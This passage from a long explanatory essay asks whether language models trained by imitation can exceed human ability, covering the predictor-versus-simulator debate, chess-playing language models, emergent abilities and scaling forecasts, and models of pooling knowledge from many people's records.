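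The argument continued for years in reviews of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. One reviewer accused the essay of making a bold claim but defending a modest one. A defender replied that Kulveit was looking at the wrong thing. The defender said the essay was about which way training pushes a model that is already at about human level, and that its examples show the push continues upward. Yudkowsky endorsed a similar reading from another commenter, who added that the same is true of practically any task, including chess and calculating digits of pi. On that reading, the claim is true but limited. Calculating pi has no human ceiling, but that doesn't tell us how many digits a particular machine will reach.

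Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that a GPT would become much smarter than a human in the limit, but he thought the difficulty of perfect prediction meant little for a system that was nowhere near it. He illustrated this on the Effective Altruism Forum with a variant of rock paper scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, encrypted with RSA. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is much harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. But a player who chooses at random wins a third of the time, and a program that did the same would not be impressive.

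Most of the essay's hardest examples are like encrypted rock paper scissors. In one, a person who has to make up random words says "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo", and an imagined mind that has read the person's social media history gives "mongo" a 20% probability. Kulveit replied that this belongs to the realm of "weird and incomprehensible Gods". He argued that a mind with limited resources would not use them to predict lists of random words or a person's random errors. The simplest way to predict systematic errors would often be to run the same faulty reasoning, which would make the predictor more like the person but no smarter.

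The loss function also gives little reward for rare feats because it counts every token equally, as Ward A, another commenter on the forum, observed. In "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of", people care whether a model can name the country, but guessing "capital" after "the" counts just as much. Suppose that one token in a million is a factor like the 53 above. Learning to factor would save 3.04 on each of those tokens and lower the average loss by about 0.000003. A slightly better command of ordinary prose that saved 0.01 on every token would lower it more than 3,000 times as much, so a network with a limited number of weights will tend to learn the prose. For a product of primes hundreds of digits long, no feasible computation will find the factor, and the best prediction spreads the probability over the numbers that could fit. A model that does this predicts as well as its resources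 allow, but it is no better at factoring than the person who wrote the list.

The hospital reports and Brahe's journal do much better on this test. Such records are common, and a model can get better at predicting them gradually, without first breaking a code. A little more medical knowledge slightly lowers the loss on many reports, even after the model's guesses are as good as a doctor's. The gains end only when the model has used every clue the text contains about the result. That point could be far above what doctors can do or only just above it, depending on how much of an illness shows up in what doctors write down.

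### Predictor or simulator

Yudkowsky's essay *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* ends by saying that GPTs are "not Imitators, nor Simulators, but Predictors". The word "simulators" comes from a 2022 essay of that name by the pseudonymous writer Janus. A commenter under Yudkowsky's essay quoted Janus's definition, which covers any model that learns by predicting parts of its data from other parts. When such a model generates text, it produces a course of events that follows the patterns it has learned. Janus compares the model to the laws of physics, which govern both goal-directed animals and rocks but have no goals themselves. Similarly, a model can produce text by a brilliant or foolish character without being that character.

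Yudkowsky objects to the idea that predicting someone mostly means being able to act like them. To give "mongo" a high probability, a mind has to work out in extraordinary detail who is talking, and he thinks this inference is much harder than saying the word. A person who predicts how a flint handaxe will chip does so without behaving like flint. The hash example supports him, because the author computed the hash from the text. A model that replayed the author's steps would have to start with the text, which is what it has to predict.

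This dispute is partly about words. The same commenter saw no real tension, because a model has to predict before anyone can use it to simulate, and traced the confusion to two meanings of "GPT". The commenter cited Cleo Nardo's distinction between "static GPT", the network that turns a text into probabilities for the next token, and "dynamic GPT", the process of running that network repeatedly on its own output. Janus's term fits the process, and Yudkowsky's fits the network. They don't disagree about a human ceiling either, since a reader of *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* thought that its argument and Janus's thesis were equivalent.

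But Nardo's distinction does matter for ability. The network does the same amount of computation for each token, no matter how hard the token is to predict. Yudkowsky took this as another reason the training task is superhuman, since people may spend days on a text that a GPT has to predict in one pass of perhaps 200 steps per token. But the fixed computation also limits what the network can learn, because some answers can't be reached in 200 steps. The process can write out intermediate results and use them later, so it can solve problems that the network can't solve in one pass.

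### Where the ability comes from

Christiano's main question was whether a model does its most useful thinking internally, to work out what a person would say, or through the reasoning it writes out when predicting that person's words. He proposed asking a model to predict how a news story will turn out, then asking it to predict the words of a person reasoning step by step about the same question. If the second method gives better forecasts, a significant part of the model's ability comes from copying steps of human reasoning, which lead the model to correct conclusions for the same reasons they lead people to them. Christiano expected each method to do better in some respects. A model learns a great deal about news stories that people never put into words, which helps it predict outcomes directly, but he thought copying human reasoning would be more useful for most economically valuable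 work.

Yudkowsky's argument applies most directly to the first kind of ability, which grows with predictive accuracy and doesn't depend on human skill. The second kind, reasoning copied from people, might still exceed human ability because a model can carry out the same steps faster, more often and with fewer mistakes. But his argument from hard-to-predict text gives no reason to expect new kinds of reasoning from it. Christiano thought that a model close to perfect prediction would have almost no use for copied reasoning. He also expected AI to transform the world well before any model came that close, so the balance between the two kinds of ability would still have to be determined by experiment.

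Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know how that experiment will turn out. In their supplement, they write that training on human text is no "fundamental limitation" and that nothing in theory prevents a system from exceeding its teachers. They also write that nobody knows whether language models in particular will learn enough to automate science, and they add in a note that models trained on the paths of orbiting bodies failed to apply Newton's mechanics. As evidence that students can exceed their teachers, If Anyone Builds It cites AlphaGo, and a later note mentions new mathematics by AI. Neither example shows how far prediction alone can go, because AlphaGo also trained on results and searched ahead, and much of the new mathematics came from systems that had also trained on results.

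## The case that the limit cannot be known in advance

Silver and Sutton expect imitation to stop somewhere near human ability, and Yudkowsky sees no reason in principle for it to stop there. Someone who accepts neither argument can still hold that nobody can predict where a particular system will stop. This position starts from the difference between designing a system to do a chosen task and training one to reproduce whatever people write or do. In the second case, the builders find out afterward which tasks the system can do.

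### A machine built for one task

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue belongs to the first kind. In May 1997 it beat Garry Kasparov, the reigning world champion, by 3.5 points to 2.5 over six games. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), a paper by three of its builders, describes how it worked. The machine tried out sequences of moves and replies, and a formula called the evaluation function scored the position at the end of each sequence. The function recognised more than 8,000 features, such as the king's safety, trapped pieces and the pawns' arrangement, and the team could adjust how much each one counted. They had added some of these features after an earlier version lost to Kasparov, 4–2, in 1996.

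The team built the evaluation function into Deep Blue's 480 chess chips, each able to examine 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. In the 1997 match, the whole machine averaged 126 million positions a second in its longer searches. In three minutes it could typically check every sequence to a depth of about 12 moves, counting each side's moves separately, and it followed the more forcing sequences further.

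Nobody at IBM could play chess as well as Deep Blue. If Anyone Builds It attributes this to Deep Blue doing some of what its programmers did at the board, such as considering several ways a game might go, but much faster and more accurately. So a machine can exceed its makers' ability. But everyone knew that Deep Blue could only play chess, because features such as its score for a trapped bishop had no use outside chess.

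Its builders did not know in advance how strong it would be. A smaller version with 24 chips beat one grandmaster, drew with a second and lost 0–2 to a third, Joel Benjamin. They had to play games to find out how well it did its one task, though they knew from the start what that task was.

Developers can still choose the task when they train a model by imitation. The builders of Maia-3 chose chess, just as the builders of AlphaGo chose Go. That choice disappears when the training data covers nearly everything people write about, as a language model's does.

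### Chess from a text predictor

In September 2023 OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a version of its language model GPT-3.5 that was tuned to follow instructions but not trained as a chatbot. Within days, people found that it could play chess. *Playing chess with large language models* (Carlini, 2023) describes how to play against it. The user supplies the heading of a game record, with the players' names and ratings, followed by the moves so far, and the model continues the record with the next move. The model is given no board and does not search ahead, but it beat Carlini, a casual player.

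*Debunking the Chessboard*, a blog post by the computer scientist Mathieu Acher, gives a more careful measurement. Acher had the model play 439 games against the chess engine Stockfish, weakened to estimated ratings from 1300 to 2000. The model completed 369 games without an illegal move and scored 38.5% in them. By the Elo formula, that score puts a player about 80 points below its opponents. Acher used a similar conversion table from FIDE, the international chess federation, and got a rating of 1743. Counting the other 70 games as losses lowered it to 1696. In most of those 70 games, the model wrote that White had won, usually when it was playing Black in a losing position, which was more like resigning than misunderstanding the rules.

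Here too, the model's rating depended on temperature. Counting every game, it was 1742 at temperature 0 and 1519 at 0.8. Acher's final estimate was 1750, give or take 50, which would put the model in roughly the top 15% of Lichess players in fast games. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the ratings of the weakened Stockfish opponents are also estimates, made for a particular version of the engine.

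In *The Chess Transformer*, Noever, Ciolino and Kalin (2020) had earlier tried to teach chess to GPT-2, a much smaller OpenAI model, by training it further on 2.8 million games. About 10% of its moves were illegal and had to be filtered out, compared with 0.3% of GPT-3.5's moves in Acher's games against Stockfish. In *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) remarked that GPT-3.5 "was never intended to play chess". They found that it predicted the move a human played 53.7% of the time, against 55.7% for a program they had trained on 91 million games for that purpose.

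That may be only partly true. OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) reports that the pretraining data for GPT-4, GPT-3.5's successor, included chess games, but only those by players rated 1800 or higher. Somebody at OpenAI had evidently thought about chess when choosing that data. GPT-3.5's training data is not public. If its chess games were selected the same way, its rating of 1750 is no higher than the ratings of the players it learned from, so its chess is not evidence that an imitator can outperform the people it imitates. GPT-3.5's chess is better evidence that developers' plans are a poor guide to what a general imitator can do.

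Results from OpenAI's other models support this. An earlier text model, text-davinci-003, made an illegal move in 72 of its 73 games. The chat version of GPT-4 was more capable in general, but it made illegal moves in 30 of 94 games against Stockfish and rated only about 1300 to 1370. Acher thought the training for chat was the most likely reason, though the prompt or the training data could also explain it. A year later, Willison (2024) reported that the blogger Dynomight had got GPT-4o, a later chat model, to play almost as well as the 2023 model by changing the prompt. Including three worked examples was one of the two changes that helped most. So a failed test doesn't show that a model lacks a skill, because people may not yet have found the prompt that brings it out.

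### Copying the thinker

Chess is one skill that users happened to look for, but there is a more general reason to expect a copy of people to have abilities that nobody planned. People learn chess, algebra and flying aircraft with brains that evolved for other problems. A system that learns to predict people across enough different activities may copy the thinking behind what they do. Because that thinking is general, the system could then take on tasks that neither its builders nor the people it learned from had tried. Centaur, a language model trained further on people's choices in psychology experiments, is an attempt to capture human behaviour across many tasks.

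Such a copy could still think faster than a person, run in many copies at once, remember far more and never get tired. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three forms that a mind far beyond ours could take. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance far exceeds anything that exists today. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Copying people offers a route to the first two forms without anyone needing to know how to build the third.

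The most faithful imitation possible would be whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain in enough detail to run a working model of it on a computer. Nobody can do this with a human brain. Someone who could would need to understand how the small parts of the brain behave but not how thinking works, and would build the emulation without choosing a task for it. Bostrom estimates that an emulation running at 10,000 times human speed could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.

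One objection is that a faithful copy has human limits by definition. A perfect copy of a chess master would lose to Stockfish just as the master does. Cohen and Hutter similarly argue that a system that did what no person has ever done would be a poor imitation of a person.

But the definition specifies only what one copy does in the time a person would take. A million copies running at 100 times human speed would do 100 million years of thinking in a year. Even if every copy only took steps that a person could have taken, together they could produce something no person has produced. Companies already do this on a small scale, as when a few thousand engineers design an airliner that none of them could design alone. Cohen and Hutter's premise about what individual people have done is therefore weak evidence of what a very large, fast group of copies could do.

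It is hard to say how much a million copies of the same person would gain by working together. They would share that person's blind spots, so their mistakes wouldn't cancel out the way different people's errors can. Some problems can be split among many workers, while others need ideas that have to come one after another. Experiments on living cells take as long as the cells take to grow. These constraints limit the group, but they give no reason to think the limit is the level of the best human.

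The argument is also weaker for language models than for emulations, because a language model learns from what people wrote and not from their brains. Carlini tested GPT-3.5 on chess positions that could be reached through either sensible moves or legal but absurd ones. A person looking at the board would play about as well either way, but GPT-3.5 solved only about half as many puzzles when the preceding moves were absurd. Carlini suggested that the model may have taken the strange moves as a sign of weak players and played at their level, or may have lost track of the board. Under either explanation, it had not copied the part of a chess player's thinking that depends only on the position. People therefore have to test how much generality a system inherits from human text.

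### Forecasting abilities from scale

Developers would not need to wait for the tests if they could forecast a model's abilities from its scale, meaning its number of weights, the amount of its training data and the computation used to train it. They can forecast its average next-token loss well, because the loss falls smoothly as scale grows, a pattern that has held over more than seven orders of magnitude. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) credits this regularity with making spending on large models less risky, even though developers can't use it to predict precisely how well a model will do a specific task.

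*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. GPT-3 models, for example, scored close to zero on three-digit addition until they reached 13 billion weights. Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from small models.

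Declaring a ceiling too early can be a mistake, as results on a test called Word in Context show. The test requires a model to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, did no better than chance when given one example. GPT-3's developers suspected that its design or its next-token training was the cause, and suggested trying a model of similar size with a bidirectional design, which can use the words after a given point as well as those before it. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion weights, later did better than chance without that change.

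Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a five-token answer gets credit only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵.

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all five right | Average number of wrong tokens |
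|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 95% | 0.05 |

The first and third columns improve steadily, while the middle one stays near zero and then rises sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under only two all-or-nothing scoring rules. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong digits instead, the jumps disappeared. Using more test questions, they also showed that the small models were already slightly better than chance.

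If this explanation were complete, forecasting would be easy in principle, because one could extrapolate the smooth quantity and convert it into the score people care about. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) reports some success with this approach on four of the tasks Wei and colleagues had listed, often predicting where the jump would occur from the results of models that were barely better than chance. But *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that on two large exams, models began to improve only once their training loss had dropped below a certain level, even when they were scored smoothly, by the probability they gave to the right answer.

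More recent work suggests that chance plays a part in whether a model gains an ability. Training starts from random weights and takes the data in a random order, both fixed by a number called the seed. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models with hundreds of different seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, those that could do the longer sums and those that mostly could not. The jump from one group to the other was real and remained under smooth scoring. The proportion of models that succeeded changed gradually with size.

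They saw the same split in a real language model after resetting its last layers 80 times and training it further on news text mixed with exam questions. Some copies of a model with half a billion weights never learned to answer in multiple-choice format, while every copy of a model three times as large did.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the cause inside the models. Language models use a mechanism called attention to decide which earlier tokens matter for predicting the next one. The researchers followed ten training runs at each of five model sizes and recorded when each model learned simple skills, such as continuing a repeated sequence. A skill appeared abruptly, at a different point in each run, and some of the small models never learned it. It appeared when certain parts of the network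 began attending to the right earlier tokens. When the researchers copied those attention patterns into a version of the model saved shortly before the skill appeared, that version could do most of the task.

On this evidence, a forecaster can estimate the chance that a model of a given size will learn a skill, but cannot predict whether it will do so in a particular training run. Both studies used only small models, and in both the larger ones learned more reliably. If the pattern holds at the largest scale, the least predictable abilities would be those a new model is only just big enough to learn, which are also the ones that matter most for finding a limit.

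### The case for steady trends

Forecasters who extrapolate trends have a good answer to part of this argument. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the training computation of leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, and notes that similar extrapolation worked reasonably well for Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip. Forecasters can also cross-check independent trends in computation, test scores and the length of tasks that models can complete. On this view, when an ability surprises people, it is usually because nobody had plotted its progress.

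The best direct evidence comes from Apple. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 training experiments and found that one formula fits scores on twelve common tests:

$$-\log(Q)=\frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

In the formula, Q is the share of questions the model gets right, C is the computation used in training, and A and α are constants fitted to each test. If α is 0.3, a model that gets 50% right would get 71% right with ten times the computation, and 84% after another tenfold increase. The researchers fitted the formula to smaller runs and used it to predict the scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger. The predictions were off by two percentage points on average and by less than six at worst, on school mathematics problems. They also note that OpenAI forecast GPT-4's score on a set of programming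 problems from runs that used a thousandth of the computation.

This shows that average scores on a known test can be predictable, but it doesn't locate a limit. One reason is that the formula assumes scores rise toward 100% as computation grows, so it could not predict a stop at human level or anywhere else, although the researchers offer a variant for tests whose answer keys contain mistakes. They also left out runs that scored within five points of chance, so the forecasts begin after a model has started to acquire the skill. At the growth rate above, a factor of 6.7 is little more than a year of progress.

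*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that such formulas often hold in controlled experiments but that real models frequently break them, in part because later training can change a model's scores a great deal without changing the computation spent on imitation. Forecasters also lack data. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, checked 62 systems and found no published training computation for 19 of the 27 closed ones, including all those released in 2026. Researchers also replace tests that have become too easy for models, and scores on the old and new tests do not always form a single curve. Costa concludes that forecasting is possible but that each forecast depends on the version of the test it uses.

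*On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes predicting how a given model will score from predicting everything that language models could ever learn to do, which might have no bound. Better data would improve the first kind of prediction. Extrapolation also helps with it, but only once a test exists and models have begun to pass it. Predicting a limit on imitation is the second kind, because the limit would have to cover tasks that nobody has yet thought to test.

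## What can be pooled from many people's records

How far imitation can go depends partly on what the human record contains, which can be studied without testing every task. A record written by many people may hold only what the best-informed of them knew, or it may hold more if one person's observations fill the gaps in another's. Cunningham's essay on the four standards, published in 2023 and revised in 2024, also contains a mathematical model of this question.

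In the model, the world is a list of hidden numbers called weights, which are unrelated to the weights inside a neural network. A question is a list of features, each +1 or −1, and its correct answer is the sum of the weights, each multiplied by its feature. People see the correct answers to a few questions, estimate the weights from them, and write down questions and answers. A learner then estimates the weights only from what people wrote. The people and the learner all start by assuming that every weight is scattered around zero to the same degree, so when the answers fix only the sum of two weights, they estimate each weight as half of that sum.

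If the records come from one person who writes down everything they saw, the learner ends up with that person's estimates and gives that person's answer to every question, right or wrong. Imitation does set a limit in this case. Cunningham derives five ways to exceed it.

| Mechanism | Why the learner gains | Hardest standard it can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | People's answers vary at random, and a learner that gives the typical answer drops the variation | The best person overall |
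| Specialization | People mostly write about what they know, so the learner copies hydrologists on water and entomologists on insects | The best person overall, with a tie against the best person on each question |
| Interpolation | One person's observations complete another's | The best person on each question |
| Priors | The learner's starting assumptions fit the world better than people's do | The best person on each question |
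| Tacit knowledge | The learner can use judgments that people make but can't explain | The best person on each question |

The sorting in the last column is only approximate, since an average of numbers can be more accurate than even the closest person's. But chess moves can't be averaged, so a learner that only picks the most likely move, as Zhang and colleagues' chess program did, can do no better than the best move somebody would have played.

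Priors matter when the learner has to go beyond its data. Suppose some quantity rises and falls in a regular cycle, and people fill the gaps between their observations with the nearest value they know. A learner that readily fits cycles could find the pattern in their records. Cunningham knew of no clear case in which a language model had done this, but noted that the wording of the prompt would matter. The question "where will Venus be on June the 16th?" leads the model to imitate a person's answer, while asking it to continue the sentence "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be" leads it to imitate an observation. If the model's priors were better than people's, only the second prompt would show it.

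With tacit knowledge, the learner instead turns a skill at judging into a skill at making. Suppose a reader's rating of a slogan goes up by 2 if it is short, down by 1 if it rhymes and up by 1 if it names the product, with the opposite effect when a feature is missing. She wrongly believes that rhyme helps, so she writes a short, rhyming slogan that names the product, and it scores 2 − 1 + 1 = 2. A learner that has seen enough of her ratings can estimate the real effect of rhyme, check all eight combinations and choose a short, unrhymed slogan that names the product, which scores 4. This requires searching through candidates or training on people's ratings, in addition to imitation. It works less well when the learner has an imperfect model of her taste, because searching for the highest predicted score tends to find slogans that the learner overrates.

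### Two people and three weights

Interpolation is the mechanism most relevant to whether a record can hold more than any of its contributors knew. Cunningham's example has two people and three weights, whose true values here are 5, 2 and 1. Both people see the question (1, 1, 1) with its answer, 5 + 2 + 1 = 8. Person A also sees (1, −1, 1), with the answer 5 − 2 + 1 = 4. Person B also sees (1, 1, −1), with the answer 5 + 2 − 1 = 6.

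A's two questions differ only in the sign of the second feature, and the answers differ by 4, so A learns that the second weight is 2. The first and third features have the same sign in both questions, so A knows only that their weights add up to 6 and guesses 3 for each. By the same reasoning, B learns that the third weight is 1 and that the other two add up to 7, and guesses 3.5 for each.

When both are asked (1, −1, −1), A answers 3 − 2 − 3 = −2 and B answers 3.5 − 3.5 − 1 = −1. A learner with both records gets the second weight, 2, from A and the third, 1, from B. It subtracts them from 8 to get the first weight, 5, and answers 5 − 2 − 1 = 2, which is correct.

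The learner reasons no better than A or B, and either of them would have got the right answer by reading the other's notes. Pooling therefore puts the learner ahead of each person separately, but not ahead of a group that shares everything it has seen. In this model, the learner is limited by the total of recorded observations. Suppose there were a fourth weight whose feature had the same sign as the first weight's feature in every recorded question. Pooling could not separate the two weights, and someone would have to observe the answer to a question in which the signs differed. So a narrower version of Silver and Sutton's argument that systems need experience of their own holds in this model.

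### What people leave out

The example relies on A and B writing down exactly what they saw. Cunningham points out that people may instead record only part of what they saw, or write answers to questions they know little about. The table shows both cases. Its last column averages the squared error over all eight questions possible with three features.

| | Estimated weights (true: 5, 2, 1) | Answer to (1, −1, −1) (correct: 2) | Average squared error |
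|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 3, 2, 3 | −2 | 8 |
| Person B | 3.5, 3.5, 1 | −1 | 4.5 |
| Learner with everything both saw | 5, 2, 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Learner with only the question they both saw | 2.67, 2.67, 2.67 | −2.67 | 8.67 |
| Learner with both people's guesses on all eight questions | 3.25, 2.75, 2 | −1.5 | 4.63 |

Taking the closer of the two people's answers on each question gives an average squared error of 2.25. All of that error comes from (1, −1, −1) and its mirror image (−1, 1, 1), where neither person has the answer. The learner with the full records has a lower error. If A and B write down only the question they have in common, the learner does worse than both of them. If they write down guesses about everything, it learns roughly the average of their beliefs. It then does better than A but slightly worse than B, and it gets wrong the questions that one of them had seen answered.

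Systems that learn from captions have trouble learning what people leave out. People who describe a photograph online rarely count the objects in it or say which is on the left. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, give the example that "at the game today!" is a more likely caption than one reporting 37 people standing behind a field. They estimated that only 0.1% of the captions in LAION, a collection of billions of images with text, use words for relative position in a way that describes the image, while 3.2% contain the word "black". Open models trained on such data scored on average 54 points below people on tests of position, counting, negation and time order. More data, larger models and captions translated from other languages did not fix this, since people everywhere leave out the same things.

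Everyone who wrote a caption could see the missing information, but they often didn't record it. When instructions asked for more detail, people wrote two to three times as many descriptions with counts and positions for the same images. Training on descriptions collected for this purpose improved models such as LLaVA-1.5. These models are several generations old, but the result shows that a larger record does not necessarily contain more of what the people who wrote it saw.

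### Writing outside one's field

The other failure concerns specialization. Suppose now that the lawyer and the doctor are each always right in their own field and right half the time in the other's, so each scores 75% on an evenly mixed test. A learner trained only on each one's answers in their own field scores 100%. Temperature plays no part, because the data contains no errors to remove.

Suppose instead that each expert writes a share g of the answers in their own field and the other expert writes the rest. At temperature 1 the learner is then right with probability g + (1 − g)/2. If g is 80%, it scores 90%. At 50% it scores 75% and merely ties with the experts, and at 20% it scores 60%, worse than either. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, prove a general condition for two experts, a and b. To beat both of them, the learner needs

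$$E\left[(r_a(x)-r_b(x))\,(g_a(x)-g_b(x))\right]>0$$

Here r is an expert's expected score on question x, g is the probability that an answer to x in the data came from that expert, and E averages over the test questions. People have to write more often about the questions they answer better than other people do.

Most subjects probably meet this condition, and Cunningham says this is why language models work so well. He also lists subjects where the most talkative people may be the least accurate, such as conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. When he asked GPT-4 for characteristics of Virgos in October 2023, it listed them as an astrologer would.

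Abreu and colleagues tested the idea with simulated experts. They built a network of facts about fictional people and places, divided it into 5,000 areas, and gave each expert good knowledge of some areas and false beliefs about the others. The researchers then trained GPT-2 further on the experts' writings. With enough experts, the model recalled nearly all the facts correctly, even when each expert knew only 1% of them. The more the experts kept to the areas they knew, the more accurate the model was.

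The experts' false beliefs came from random substitutions, so two experts rarely made the same mistake. Real people share misconceptions, which are harder to remove. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that copied frequencies would give the correct solution half the probability. When the wrong solutions contained varied errors, a model with 86 million weights gave the correct one 59%. When they all followed one consistent false rule, the correct solution's share stayed between 43% and 49% at every size tested. It fell below half mainly because the false solutions were slightly shorter. Correct solutions did get more probability than those following one other false rule, which changed only the first multiplication,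 and Krestnikov has no full explanation for this.

A learner can do better than counting how often each claim appears if it can tell who wrote what. *Taken out of context* (2023) trained language models on contradictory descriptions of fictional chatbots from two news sources, along with further descriptions that named no source but matched one of the two. The models learned to give that source's answer. According to *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), current models also favor more credible sources when documents in the prompt disagree, but repeating a claim from a less credible source can reverse the preference.

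### Facts scattered across documents

In Cunningham's model, the learner combines observations automatically because it solves for all the weights at once. A neural network is not guaranteed to do this. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) describes a test similar to the three-weight example. The researchers gave five well-known cities code names such as "City 50337" and trained GPT-3.5 further on about 5,000 short records for each. Each record gave the distance or direction between the coded city and a known one at least 2,000 kilometers away. A single distance leaves a circle of possible places on the globe, so it takes several records to locate the city.

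After training, the model could often identify City 50337 as Paris, place it in France, and describe what people eat there. It did this with no records in its prompt and without writing out any reasoning. When the researchers put up to 200 of the records into the prompt of a copy that had not been trained on them, it essentially failed. They call the ability unreliable, and smaller models had more trouble with complicated patterns. Still, the model combined the records with geography it had already learned to infer something that no single document in its new training data contained.

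Combining two specific facts has proved harder. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) invented 693 couples and trained models on separate documents stating, for example, that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then asked the models where Russ's spouse was born. Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and two versions of GPT-4o could all state the separate facts. The models usually answered correctly when they could write out the intermediate step, but when they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance on couples whose facts had never appeared together in training.

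A network computes in layers, so it has to look up the spouse in an earlier layer than the birthplace. Balesni and colleagues forced a model to store the facts in that order, and it still failed to combine them. Models succeeded when the two facts had appeared in the same document, or when one of them was an ordinary fact from the original training. For example, models taught that Kevin's favorite programming language is Python could often name the creator of Kevin's favorite language. The researchers warn that the failure may be partly due to the artificial way the models learned the invented facts.

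Tests on real facts gave similar results. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models, with reasoning mode off, on questions such as the birth year of the director of *Jaws*. It used only questions for which the model knew every separate fact. The results below are for three of the models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron.

| Facts to join | Facts in the model's memory | Facts in the prompt, under invented names |
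|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37% to 64% | 100% |
| 3 | | 94% or more |
| 4 or more | 12% or less | Falling, to 29% or less at 6 facts |

This is the reverse of what happened with the coded cities, where training worked and the prompt didn't. But the tasks differ. Thousands of records reflect a city's location, and each one pushes the network's weights in a consistent direction. The link between a film's director and a birth year may occur in only a few texts, and next-token prediction rewards joining the two facts only when doing so helps predict some text.

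Models trained only to imitate may fail to combine facts even in easier cases. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports on models with 8 billion weights that had learned from a trillion tokens of text. The prompt gave three birth years and three statements that someone was born in the same year as someone else, then asked for a birth year that could be found only by combining one of each. No model reliably beat guessing, which is right a third of the time. The models Detkov and colleagues tested did this kind of task perfectly, so the difference must come from their greater size, better data or later training. The strongest closed models have gone further. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model from 2026, can often combine four or five facts without writing out any steps, though it has also had a lot of training on results.

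Models can combine different people's knowledge more easily when they write out intermediate steps. Abreu and colleagues trained a model with a billion weights on facts from simulated experts, then asked questions that each needed one fact from each of two experts. The model answered 34% correctly, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts, and varying the phrasing in the training texts raised this to 37%. When the model wrote down the intermediate answer first, it got more than 60%. With that answer written down, the model only has to recall a fact that one expert knew, which turns a problem of interpolation into one of specialization. A network can therefore hold many people's knowledge without being able to combine it in one pass, so a test that forbids written steps will underestimate what the model has pooled.

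### Languages with no common speaker

Translation could be a clearer example of pooling. A model might learn one language from some people and a second from others, then translate between the two although nobody speaks both. Cunningham thought this possible in principle but knew of no explicit confirmation. He also cited GPT-3's ability to answer questions in Catalan, which made up about 0.02% of its training data, as a sign that it could tell Catalan speakers things none of them knew. That inference is weak, because nearly all Catalan speakers also read Spanish and many read English.

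Language models translate between languages without training on paired texts for them, and *Nsanku* (2026), a test of 19 models on 43 Ghanaian languages, reports that they do this for hundreds of languages. But *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) attributes this ability in base models to bilingual snippets that happened to be in their training data, written by people who knew both languages. It also notes that results for distant language pairs improve when the model goes through English. Two interpreters who share English can do the same in relay. A model that translated this way would beat every individual translator on that pair, but not the two interpreters together.

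The widest coverage comes from a translation system that researchers at Meta built. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) reports useful translation from 1,600 languages and into about 1,200. These 1,600 languages make almost 1.3 million pairs, many of which must have no common speaker. But the team's largest test of writing in rare languages translated Bible texts from English into 1,560 languages, so it doesn't show how well the system handles pairs with no common speaker. In that test, general language models often understood a language but could not write anything close to it, which suggests that translating into a rare language is harder than translating from one.

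A direct test could use Bible verses instead of a bilingual judge. Many small languages have a Bible, usually translated from a third language, so the same verse in both languages could serve as the answer key. The key would be rough because two translators may render a verse differently, and the testers would have to make sure the model had not memorized the verses during training.

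## Chess and Go programs trained to copy human moves

A learner trained on many people's records can come to know more than any one of them. Programs that copy human moves in chess and Go can outplay the people they copy in a simpler way, by making fewer mistakes, which takes no extra knowledge. Researchers can measure this gain well because games have results, people and programs can be rated on the same scale, and several programs have trained only on human moves and choose moves without searching ahead.

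### How a vote removes errors

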